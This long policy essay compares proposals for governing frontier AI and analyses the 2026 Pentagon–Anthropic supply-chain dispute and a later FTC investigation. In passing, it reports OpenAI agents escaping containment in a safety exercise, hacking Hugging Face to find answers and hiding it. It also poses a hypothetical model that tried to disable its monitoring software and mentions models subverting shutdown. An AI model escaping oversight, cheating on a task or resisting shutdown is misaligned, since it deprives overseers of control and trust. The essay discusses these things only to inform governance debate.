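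Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people. The expected loss is one death, which American regulators value at about $10 million. If a smaller accident has a one-in-a-hundred chance of reaching court, the extra damages in that case would have to be $1 billion for the company to take the whole risk into account.

The economic reasoning is neat, but a jury would need to believe the one-in-a-million figure, and American courts usually limit punitive damages to a few times the actual loss. The approach also assumes that small accidents tend to come before large ones. Nuclear power is a discouraging precedent for relying on insurers to cover the worst cases. In the 1950s, insurers wouldn't fully cover a major reactor accident, so Congress capped operators' liability.

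Liability appeals to people who distrust regulators, but others support it too. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that liability is necessary but not sufficient. They want both courts and an agency involved, which suggests that they don't fully trust either.

### Private oversight in return for legal protection

Under Ball's proposal, private bodies authorised and overseen by government would check whether AI companies meet a heightened standard of care. Companies could choose whether to join, and those that did would be protected from lawsuits when customers misuse their models, though not from claims under civil rights or consumer protection law. Government could authorise any number of these bodies, and they would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking.

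Ball has worked at free-market think tanks and served briefly in Trump's White House in 2025. He borrows Friedrich Hayek's distinction between rules that aim at a particular outcome and rules that only set up a fair process for solving problems. He argues that because nobody knows yet which safety standards will work, it is better to try several than to let one agency choose. He also says researchers arguably don't understand most of how AI systems work, doubts that anyone will ever be able to control them perfectly, and thinks a free society has a legitimate interest in preventing catastrophic misuse. He wants "a modicum of order" but doesn't think total control is possible or obviously desirable.

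Supporters have to trust the certifiers not to compete by being lenient, since the companies choose which certifier to use. Ball includes safeguards against such a race to the bottom, and a government that authorises a certifier can presumably stop doing so. But it would first have to notice the problem, and then it would need some of the expertise that private oversight was supposed to make unnecessary. If a lenient certifier went undetected, the victims of a misused model would also have lost their right to sue its developer. Amodei rejects this exchange of compliance for protection from liability.

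AI companies risk breaking antitrust law if they share safety information with one another. Ball suggests that a certifier could pass it between them, an idea that might appeal to people who dislike the rest of the plan.

### A halt, or a single project

International designs differ most over whether anyone should build superhuman AI yet. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would bar everyone from building it for now. The treaty's best-known supporters at the institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, have libertarian sympathies, and the draft relies more on the United States and China wanting to catch each other cheating than on goodwill.

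Kokotajlo's maximal proposal would confine all research on artificial general intelligence to a single United Nations AGI Project. A diverse group of countries could see what was happening inside, vote on each major training run, and send their own experts to argue about whether it was safe.

Much would depend on the voting rule, which Kokotajlo's sketch leaves open. Imagine five countries whose experts judge independently. Each approves a safe run 90% of the time and mistakenly approves a dangerous one 30% of the time:

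| Votes needed | Safe runs approved | Dangerous runs approved |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 99% | 16% |
| 5 of 5 | 59% | 0.2% |

The numbers are invented, and unanimity would protect people less than in this example because real experts would read the same papers and make some of the same mistakes. But anyone who thinks a single dangerous run could end the world will still want something close to unanimity and accept the delays. A majority will be enough for people who expect mistakes to be recoverable or who think delay would kill many people. Two people with the same opinion of the United Nations could therefore disagree about which voting rule to use.

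The project also requires more trust in experts than the halt does. Its members would have to tell a safe run from a dangerous one, whereas the draft treaty assumes that nobody can do so reliably yet. If they judged poorly, or if one bloc took control of the votes, there would be no rival project to learn from or to resist that bloc.

Kokotajlo proposed the minimal rule and the United Nations project in the same comment, and said there were many options in between. He would also have been happy with a pause but thought companies were too powerful to allow one. Evidently a person can support very different amounts of government depending on what seems achievable.

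### Open global investment

Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) takes almost the opposite approach to internationalism. One or more ordinary companies would develop advanced AI, and people, funds and governments worldwide could buy shares in them. Governments would set a framework for responsible development, while stronger corporate governance and protection against expropriation would reassure investors. Bostrom compares this model with projects modelled on the Manhattan Project, on CERN (the European physics laboratory) and on Intelsat, which began as an intergovernmental satellite organisation. He calls his model very imperfect but thinks it has advantages in inclusiveness and practicality, especially if time is short.

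Bostrom had earlier offered reasons for stronger global governance in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which considers what could stop anyone at all from destroying civilisation. His later paper considers who should own a technology that a few companies are already building, and how to make other countries less afraid of being left out. Bostrom moves a long way from state towards market as the problem changes, but the two papers don't contradict each other, because his investment model leaves room for international agreements.

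Shareholders and boards would make most decisions under the host government's rules. The obvious weakness is that the host government, probably the American one, could use its police and army to seize the company in a crisis, which could leave foreign shareholders with little. The model also gives influence to people with savings. A pension fund in Norway could buy a large stake, while a farmer in Malawi could buy almost nothing. Even if many people owned shares, a few might control the company, because founders of listed companies often keep special voting rights.

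### Public ownership and the Sanders–Casar bill

Supporters of public ownership believe that the profit motive makes AI dangerous. If a government owned a leading laboratory, nobody there would need to please investors by releasing a model early. Milder versions keep existing companies private and build a public alternative. The security expert Bruce Schneier has argued for AI models developed by public bodies, and SB 53, California's transparency law, also started work on a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

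Supporters of a public AI laboratory have to trust the present government and all its successors. Such a laboratory would remove the pressure for quarterly profits but not the pressure to win elections or arms races. It would also give a future government the exclusive access to powerful AI that worries people who study coups. A public computing cluster for universities carries much less of this risk than a nationalised Anthropic.

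Although Bernie Sanders calls himself a democratic socialist and Representative Greg Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, their bill relies on bans and regulation and would not nationalise anything. According to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, it would forbid any person or entity to develop or deploy superintelligent AI, and pause other advanced development until a new cabinet-level agency had set up rules and a review process. The agency would monitor models throughout their lives and supervise both the removal of dangerous abilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the ban could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", or forced dissolution. The United States would also seek agreements to stop superintelligence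 elsewhere.

The language of Sen. Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence is more socialist than its mechanism. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, promised to stop "AI oligarchs" from building machines that humans cannot control. The announcement also cited an incident that could alarm a libertarian as much as a socialist, in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment, and tried to hide what they were doing, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported.

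The bill's ban rests on a complicated definition. It covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", any system that could easily be modified to do so, and any system capable of disempowering humanity. The leading models of 2026 arguably meet the first test already, in which case the ban would outlaw products that people use every day. If they don't, someone at the agency would have enormous power to decide what counts as a broad range.

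Sanders's other bill needs much less interpretation. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which he introduced in March, would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. An inspector could tell whether construction had stopped without knowing anything about machine learning. But the rule covers only new construction, so it would not limit existing data centres or better use of the chips inside them.

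### Decentralised defence

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, distrusts concentrated power in both companies and governments. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he proposed "d/acc" (defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential acceleration). People would speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as better air filtration against pandemics, software that can be proved free of certain flaws, and tools that help the public check claims online. This approach requires no one's approval and creates no central authority that a tyrant could capture.

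Supporters of d/acc have to trust that defence can keep up with attack. It might against computer viruses, because a defender can repair the same flaw on millions of machines. It seems much less likely against an AI that can outthink every defender. Air filters are also no help if one attack in a thousand gets through and a single success is enough to cause disaster. This is why d/acc appeals most to people who fear misuse and tyranny more than an AI that escapes control.

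Buterin seems aware of the gap. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, he also discussed making users, deployers and developers liable for harm and, if that wasn't enough, a "soft pause" that could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would run only if they received fresh digital signatures each week from several international bodies. The same signatures would work for every chip, so the bodies couldn't switch off one country's machines and leave another's running. This design centralises the power to halt the chips but reflects distrust of whoever holds that power. The bodies could still stop everyone for a bad reason.

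Leicht, in *The New AI Policy Frontier*, sympathises with decentralised proposals but thinks they are politically difficult. Governments like to keep a way to intervene. When they have let technologies decentralise, as with the internet, it was mostly because they recognised the technology's importance too late, but they already know that AI matters. Companies also have reasons to resist designs that keep people involved in the work. Teams of humans and computers were better at chess than computers alone for only a short time, and a firm that could drop the human would save money. Leicht advises separating ordinary economic uses from military ones, though he suspects that the best systems for both will be much the same.

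### The designs side by side

| Design | Who decides | What power they hold | Whom supporters must trust | If that trust is misplaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public reporting | The company | To build and release; the state punishes silence and lies | Journalists, researchers, voters | A known danger goes ahead |
| SB 1047 | The company, with the attorney general able to sue | To release a model it judges safe | Developers, auditors, courts | A lawsuit comes too late |
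| Amodei's 2026 plan | A federal agency and licensed testers | To block training, internal use and release | Officials who follow a set procedure | The agency plays favourites or clears a dangerous model; states and courts remain |
| Liability and insurance | Courts and insurers | To make companies pay | Judges, juries, actuaries | The company is bankrupt or nobody is left to sue |
| Private governance | Competing certifiers | To grant or refuse legal protection | Certifiers and the government overseeing them | Lax certifiers, and victims of misuse who can't sue |
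| Treaty to halt development | A council led by the US and China | To ban training and inspect chips | Rival states to watch each other | A shared exemption, or a halt that never ends |
| United Nations project | Member states, by vote | To approve every major training run | National experts and diplomats | One failure, with no rival project to correct it |
| Open global investment | Boards and shareholders | To direct the companies | Markets and the host government | Seizure by the host, or rule by the wealthy |
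| Public ownership | The government or a public board | To run laboratories or computing power | This government and later ones | Rulers get the strongest AI |
| Sanders–Casar bill | A new cabinet-level agency | To enforce a ban and supervise destruction | Officials who interpret the definition | The ban reaches ordinary products or misses dangerous ones |
| Decentralised defence | Everyone | To build and use protective technology | Inventors and users to outpace attackers | One successful attack does the damage |

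### One dangerous model under three designs

Suppose a company has just trained a model that can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. In 3 of 200 internal tests, the model also tried to switch off the software that monitors it. The company wants to use the model in its own research next week and sell it in two months.

Under Amodei's plan, the company would have assessed the risks before training and would have to assess them again before using the model internally. On-site evaluators would probably hear about the three tests even if managers preferred not to disclose them. Licensed testers would examine the model, and the agency would decide whether the risk was acceptable. It might allow researchers to study the model but forbid its sale. The company would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using the model to develop a successor. An official would have to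 judge whether 3 failures in 200 are too many and defend that judgement, because no formula can determine the answer.

Under Ball's framework, the outcome depends first on whether the company has joined. If it has, its certifier might insist on better safeguards before confirming that the company meets the standard of care. But the company can leave, and it has a reason to go ahead without protection if it expects misuse lawsuits to cost $200 million and a delay to cost $1 billion in lost sales. If the certifier approves and a customer then makes the pathogen, the victims can't sue the developer over that misuse. The protection doesn't seem to cover an attack the model started by itself, so the company would have a stronger financial motive to fix the monitoring problem than the pathogen problem.

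Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the company couldn't have trained the model during the pause. Once the agency was running, the most important decision would be whether the model counted as superintelligence. Agency officials would make that decision, and company executives couldn't pay to ignore it. If the model counted, officials would supervise its destruction, even if it was useful in medicine. If it didn't, they would supervise the removal of its tendency to interfere with monitoring, then apply whatever other rules they had written.

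### What comes from trust and what comes from the danger

Ball and Amodei disagree mainly about institutions. Both think frontier AI could do catastrophic harm, and both want outsiders to inspect the companies. But Ball expects a central regulator to serve organised interests, while Amodei thinks procedure and outside scrutiny can restrain it. Beliefs about the danger still matter, because Ball's competing certifiers would learn partly from failures. His design would make much less sense to someone who expected the first serious mistake to be impossible to recover from.

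Amodei and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about AI rather than about government. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that people can make the risks very small with the right choices, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. If he changed his mind on that point, his statement would commit the company to stopping, even if his opinion of Congress stayed the same. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts his optimism without arguing for it, and that Anthropic's precautions are still "woefully inadequate". Amodei also has political reasons against a general pause, since he doesn't want authoritarian states to build the technology first and doubts that a pause is feasible.

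His proposals also grew much stronger between January and November 2026, moving from surgical intervention to a power to block training. AI improved a great deal in those months, and nothing suggests that he gained a higher opinion of officials. The simplest explanation is that he came to see AI as more dangerous, though his company's commercial position also changed.

Kokotajlo's United Nations project and Buterin's d/acc differ both in their politics and in the dangers they emphasise. Buterin fears any single centre of power and gives more weight to dangers that many separate defenders can counter. Someone who shared his politics but expected a single runaway system to defeat every defence would probably start with the soft pause and treat air filters as secondary.

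How dangerous AI is and how far to trust government are separate questions, and a bigger intervention doesn't always require more trust. A ban on training above a fixed number of operations leaves officials far less to decide than licensing does. Someone who thinks AI is extremely dangerous and officials are unreliable can consistently prefer the ban, which is roughly Yudkowsky's position, while someone who sees less danger and trusts officials more might prefer licensing.

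Giving officials less discretion does not necessarily reduce the force they need. An inspector enforcing the draft treaty would have little to interpret, but would need access to every large data centre in the world and a government willing to act on their findings. The fixed number would also have to fall as algorithms improved, and someone would have to choose each new one.

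## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as a test of trust in government

In early 2026 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop two limits on how the military could use its models, and punished the company when it refused. Many AI safety advocates opposed the government's actions. Critics saw a contradiction in people who had spent years asking the government to control AI now defending a company against it. The dispute also tests the benevolent-government assumption in a way forecasts can't, because a real administration had to choose how to use powers it already held.

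### The contract and the designation

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. Rita Lin, the federal district judge in California who heard one of the company's two lawsuits, recounts the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon cleared Anthropic to support classified projects after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this time, the terms of use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI would make the decision to kill without a human. These limits were purely contractual, since Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of stopping it.

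In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a new clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Amodei argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address, and that Claude wasn't reliable enough to be trusted with killing. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told him these concerns were "understandable" but gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

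Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. About an hour later Hegseth accused it of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism. The administration's wider campaign against the movement came seven months later. Hegseth also announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Within hours OpenAI had made its own deal with the Pentagon, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

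Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March, relying on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, one of his under secretaries. Michael called Anthropic a "hostile party" that might disable or alter its model during a military operation. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws, which define a supply chain risk differently.

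| | Section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Enacted | 2010 | 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions and other subversion | Also covers someone who may "manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Designation lawful by 2 votes to 1, 25 September 2026 |

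Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and argued mainly that it could no longer trust the company. Lin found this hard to reconcile with the government's behaviour in April, when White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model and news reports said that the National Security Agency had begun using it.

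Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the appeals court's majority was willing to assume Anthropic had "noble intentions", but held that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic couldn't switch off a model it had already delivered, but it shaped the behaviour of each new version through training, and the Pentagon could hardly keep using old versions forever. The majority agreed that the company's advocacy of AI safety was protected speech, but concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for supporting regulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant the law to cover deceptive subversion, not a supplier's open enforcement of its own terms, and warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would face the same choice.

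Biden appointed Lin and Trump appointed the two judges in the majority, but the first President Bush appointed Henderson, so the disagreement isn't simply partisan. On motive, the majority is probably right that the refusal started the dispute, but the refusal doesn't explain why the response went so far. If Hegseth had only wanted a supplier without conditions, he could have ended the contract, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help him do so. A ban on unrelated business between Anthropic and other private companies looks much more like punishment. That ban was part of the case before Lin, who found that nothing in the 2010 law authorised it.

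ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) notes that Lin's decision still stands, as does the designation under the 2018 law. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reported. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote in late November that the court would probably agree to do so, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The two sides had not settled. Meanwhile, Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reported in September that the Pentagon had nearly finished moving its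 classified AI work off Claude.

### The charge of hypocrisy

The investor Marc Andreessen wrote that everyone who had been "in favor of government control of AI" now opposed it. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours who has long called for more government oversight of AI, replied to him and two other critics in an essay recorded on 25 March. Wiblin compares the situation to a law that lets a fire chief close streets for public safety. Someone who supports that law can still object if the chief closes streets at random and demands bribes to let people through. Wiblin thinks Andreessen reduces a complicated subject to a single scale from less government control to more, when what matters is how and why the government intervenes.

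This is a good answer to the charge as Andreessen put it, because advocates had asked the government to limit what AI developers and users could do, while the Pentagon wanted limits removed. Eliezer Yudkowsky had explicitly included governments and their armed forces in his call for a halt, so siding with Hegseth would have been inconsistent.

The charge is stronger against advocates who argued simply that AI was too important to leave to private companies. In this dispute a private company was deciding what the military could do with AI, and these advocates welcomed that. They can still reply that Congress should have set the limits and that a contract was a poor substitute, but then they should regard Anthropic's stand as a stopgap rather than a model.

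Opposition to the designation also extended far beyond AI safety advocates. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting Anthropic from the libertarian Cato Institute, the American Civil Liberties Union, 149 former judges, a group of Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google. Dean Ball, who opposes a central AI regulator, also joined one. The only outside brief for the government came from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. Many of Anthropic's supporters had never wanted government control of AI, and for them the case was about free speech or the limits of a procurement law.

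### The argument from power

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, instead criticized Anthropic as naive. According to Wiblin, Thompson starts from the idea that international law mostly reflects power and applies the same reasoning to domestic politics. On this view, if AI is as powerful as Amodei says, a company that builds it is creating a rival to the US military, and no state will tolerate that. Anthropic could either accept a subordinate position or expect the government to try to destroy it.

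Wiblin replies that Thompson moves from predicting what powerful people will do to saying that others should accept it. He also doubts that the prediction explains this case. He argues that a government that feared private companies with the power of nuclear states would worry about all of them, propose legislation, and try to keep AI researchers on its side. The US government instead singled out Anthropic, the company that had done most to warn it, and signed a contract with a competitor.

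Wiblin's distinction between prediction and approval is sound, but Thompson doesn't need to approve of the government to be right that resistance was unwise. Events since March have not fit either argument well, since Anthropic was neither subservient nor destroyed. It kept its two limits and sold shares to the public in November, although it warned investors in its prospectus that the government's attitude could cost it revenue, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The government's interest in Mythos showed that it also needed the company, which gave Anthropic some leverage.

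Wiblin hoped that a court victory would create a precedent protecting the whole industry. Lin ruled for Anthropic, but for now the appeals court has set a precedent that helps the government. CCIA, an industry group that had supported Anthropic, complained in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision left contractors less certain of what counts as a supply chain risk. By autumn, officials were also running a testing scheme for frontier models that looked much like licensing. The scheme is better evidence for Thompson's general view that states will want control of powerful AI than anything that had happened by March, but it doesn't show that concern about control was behind the designation.

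### The argument from democracy

Palmer Luckey, the founder of the military contractor Anduril, asked, "Should our military be regulated by our elected leaders, or corporate executives?" He argued that even a harmless-looking condition, such as a ban on targeting innocent civilians, requires somebody to decide who counts as a civilian and what counts as targeting. If the condition is in a supplier's contract, the supplier gets a say in those decisions.

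Michael said in a sworn declaration that in December 2025, during the negotiations, Anthropic's leaders had suggested the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the limits. A general would understandably find that intolerable. Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. According to media reports that Anthropic itself submitted to the court, the company had raised concerns with Palantir about the January raid that captured Venezuela's president. Amodei later told the Pentagon that he had no objection to how it had used Claude.

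Wiblin accepts that this is a reasonable ground for the Pentagon to find another supplier, but denies that it justifies forcing a company to supply something it objects to. He thinks Luckey confuses democracy with obedience to whoever is in office. He adds that a far-sighted secretary might want contractual limits as protection against a less scrupulous successor, and that the contract didn't let Anthropic cut the military off suddenly.

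The strongest part of his answer is the distinction between dropping a supplier and punishing it, which some defenders of the Pentagon partly accept. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, says that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. Thayer objects to a company keeping control over lawful uses of its product while the military depends on it as a supplier.

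Wiblin's appeal to public opinion is weaker. He cites a poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support AI companies' restrictions on military use as to oppose them. But popular support doesn't make Amodei accountable to voters, and a different poll next year wouldn't oblige him to change the contract. Luckey could reply that it is Congress's job to turn such opinions into law. That is true, but it also counts against Hegseth, because Congress had never decided that the military must have AI without conditions. The demand came from the Pentagon, and in January Hegseth extended it by memorandum to all the department's AI contracts.

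### The non-proliferation trap

*The Non-Proliferation Trap*, a paper from the Indian think tank the Takshashila Institution, blames the safety movement's own rhetoric for the dispute. It argues that Anthropic and other laboratories spent years comparing AI to nuclear weapons, partly to present themselves as responsible guardians of AI. If the comparison is right, an elected government has a stronger claim to control AI than any company does. The laboratories hadn't expected a government to accept that AI was so dangerous and then reject them as its guardians.

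This is persuasive as a warning about rhetoric. The United States didn't let a private company set the terms for using its nuclear weapons. However, Congress passed a law in 1946 that put atomic energy under a civilian commission, so the comparison supports public control but not an ultimatum from a defence secretary. It also doesn't explain what the Pentagon did, because Hegseth never proposed to take AI away from private companies. He told Amodei that he had many other suppliers to choose from.

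Safety researchers have long warned that nobody fully understands how large models work or can guarantee their behaviour, and this less dramatic argument hurt Anthropic's case more. Michael's memorandum called Claude a black box that might contain hidden biases. At the July hearing, government lawyers described AI models as "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon couldn't inspect them like hardware. The two judges who later ruled for the government had made similar remarks in May, as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported. One said that "the model is still unpredictable". An argument for caution about all AI had become a reason to defer to an official who distrusted one company. One reply is that OpenAI's models are just as opaque, which the government effectively conceded before Lin.

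### Whether advocates can choose how a power is used

Wiblin shows that advocates can consistently support one use of government power and oppose another. That doesn't answer public choice critics such as Maxwell Tabarrok, who doubt that advocates will get to choose how the government uses its power. They would ask whether the town in Wiblin's comparison should let its fire chief close streets at all if it knows that some chiefs take bribes. Most towns do, because fires are dangerous and prosecutors can charge a corrupt chief. Whether a government should be able to block AI models likewise depends on how dangerous the models are and on who can stop officials from abusing that power.

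The critics have some support on this point. According to Lin, Congress passed the 2010 law because it feared attacks on military networks through a global supply chain, and the Pentagon's own instructions two years later mentioned "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The legislators who wrote the law had no say when Hegseth used it against an American company that had openly refused a contract term.

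But AI safety advocates hadn't created either supply chain law or the Defense Production Act, and Hegseth could have done the same if every AI bill since 2023 had failed. Leaving AI unregulated therefore doesn't protect AI companies from the government. Whether a new law would give the government more power over them depends on the law. The Pentagon could only cut Anthropic off from government and military business, whereas a licensing agency under the same president might have withheld permission to release Claude to anyone. A law against mass domestic surveillance by AI would have restricted the government instead, and Anthropic would not have needed to put that limit in a contract.

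The government also lost under the 2010 law and won under the 2018 law in large part because Congress wrote about an adversary in the first and any person in the second. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the older law's narrower definition. This effect of a law's wording supports the short, closed list of dangers in Amodei's November 2026 plan.

His plan also relies on a fixed procedure, and the case is less encouraging on that point. The 2018 law normally requires notice before an exclusion. Hegseth skipped the notice by claiming urgency, and the majority held that any mistake was harmless because Anthropic had argued against the exclusion afterwards and lost. Courts tend to give officials such latitude when national security is involved, and an agency that tested models for cyberattacks and biological weapons would deal with national security nearly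 every day.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is evidence against the claims that officials mean well and that power will stay in good hands, which are two of the four in the benevolent-government assumption. One dispute can't show how often governments abuse their powers, but advocates who assumed either claim should now give more weight to what happens when officials misuse a law.

### What advocates proposed afterwards

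Some proposals published after March do try to restrain the executive. Cullen O'Keefe's plan of May 2026 would require Congress to approve the government's most sensitive uses of AI, including domestic intelligence. This would put into law roughly the kind of limit that Anthropic could set only by contract.

Others would give the executive more power. Amodei is one of them, even though the government had targeted his own company. In January he favored surgical intervention, but by November he supported a federal power to block models, with safeguards. The dispute evidently didn't persuade him that Washington should have less authority over AI. The Sanders–Casar bill of September 2026 goes further and would create a cabinet-level agency able to enforce a ban on superintelligence. The president, who had called Anthropic's staff "Leftwing nut jobs", would presumably choose the agency's head.

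The dispute probably explains little of this. Forethought had published its work on AI-enabled coups in 2025, and in his January essay Amodei had already warned of "AI-enabled totalitarianism" and called for a hard line against abuses within democracies. The dispute seems to have provided a vivid example of an existing worry. Asking the same advocates about their trust in Congress, courts and the president before and after February would have tested this better than comparing a few documents by different people.

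Some advocates may have shifted their trust to Anthropic instead, which would be odd for a movement that wants outsiders to inspect AI companies. One commenter on Wiblin's essay said they knew nobody in the effective altruist community who had sided with the government, but had seen many people become less critical of Anthropic simply because it was standing up to an obvious wrongdoer.

### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

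A second federal intervention is harder to judge. In October 2026, CBS News reported that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation it opened that summer. The commission reportedly wanted records of safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. According to Axios, it later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and people at other AI companies received similar demands.

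Many safety advocates want a public body with the legal power to find out what went wrong inside a laboratory, and the investigation, taken at face value, is close to that. Investigators also had plenty to ask about, including the OpenAI agents that had escaped a safety exercise and hacked another company. OpenAI received a subpoena too, even though it had accepted a Pentagon contract when Anthropic wouldn't, so the investigation doesn't look like a simple continuation of Hegseth's quarrel with Anthropic.

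After February, though, Anthropic has reason to be suspicious of any federal demand. The commission is using its general power over unfair or deceptive practices rather than a law about AI, and the broad wording of that power gives its staff wide discretion. A deception case usually depends on a gap between what a company told its customers and what it did, so a company that publishes detailed safety commitments gives investigators more statements to check than one that promises nothing. If the commission pursued every broken promise and ignored companies that had made none, it would discourage the openness that transparency laws are meant to produce.

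Anthropic has said the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models. An order to correct a false claim about safeguards would be ordinary consumer protection, unlike an order to make Claude more willing to do what the government asks.

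## Whether ideology or something else explains the proposals

Ideology, estimates of the danger, money and coalition politics are the four main explanations for what safety advocates propose, and several can be true of the same person. For example, nine months after the federal government blacklisted Anthropic, Dario Amodei's company, he asked for a federal power to block AI models. He may have more faith in government than his critics do, or he may have become more worried about AI. He may also have wanted rules that suit Anthropic, or terms that Democrats in Congress would accept.

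The evidence is patchy, but each factor seems to explain something different. People's estimates of the danger from AI best explain how drastic a measure they want, and their trust in institutions best explains whom they want to run it. Coalition politics affects which version of a proposal they campaign for. Money explains much of the movement's size but less of what it proposes.

### Four ways ideology could shape a proposal

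The claim that ideology shapes a proposal could mean several things, and each makes a different prediction:

- Ideology could select who joins. The movement's proposals should then change when people with other politics arrive, even if the evidence about AI stays the same.
- It could supply a premise that nobody defends, such as the good behaviour of government. Advocates should then change their proposals when events show the premise to be false.
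- It could colour how people read the evidence. Those who dislike regulation should then think AI less dangerous than equally well-informed people who like it.
- It could limit the remedies people consider. Socialists, libertarians and nationalists who are equally worried should then propose different institutions.

There is some evidence that who joins the movement affects what it proposes. The older AI safety communities contain few conservatives, and the agenda widened when populists joined, to include Bernie Sanders's call for a moratorium on data centres and Steve Bannon's demand to cut China off from American chips. But AI also advanced quickly in those years, so the new members may not be the only reason the agenda widened.

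The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic tested the premise about government, with mixed results. Some later proposals would restrain the executive, while Amodei's would give it more power along with more safeguards.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares both have libertarian sympathies, which gave them a reason to find the danger small, but they concluded that it was enormous. Two people prove little, but their conclusion is hard to explain if politics shapes how advocates judge the evidence, and especially if advocates exaggerate the danger because they like regulation.

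The evidence best supports the prediction about remedies. Sanders and Bannon are both alarmed about AI but disagree about who should act, and the same is true of Amodei and Dean Ball.

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, looked at how a group's picture of the future might narrow its options. They compared one text from each of three camps: a statement of the problem by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", and the research philosophy of DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute. They asked what future each text describes, who wins and loses in it, what part technology plays, and how much control people still have.

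The three texts agree on very little, but each presents the future as nearly fixed unless people adopt its remedy. The institute proposes a global "off switch", Andreessen proposes free markets, and DAIR proposes community control. Oldenburg and Papyshev think this view of the future crowds out more modest rules that officials could revise as they learned. They see the same thinking in President Biden's executive order, which used a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations and so treated a model's size as a sign of its danger.

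A practical explanation for that threshold is that officials can count operations but can't yet measure danger. Someone who wants an off switch may have considered milder rules and decided they would fail. The study uses only one text per camp, so it can't show how much people within a camp disagree. It describes existential-risk advocates as pushing for centralised control, which fits the draft treaty but not Vitalik Buterin's decentralised defence or Daniel Kokotajlo's reporting rule. Oldenburg and Papyshev also say they don't know how these ideas reach policymakers.

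### Similar politics, different estimates of the danger

If people's proposals depend on how dangerous they think AI is, people with similar politics should propose different things when they disagree about the danger. Yudkowsky and Ball both favour markets, but Ball wants competing private certifiers. Yudkowsky doesn't expect society to survive the early mistakes such certifiers would make, and he wants a worldwide halt.

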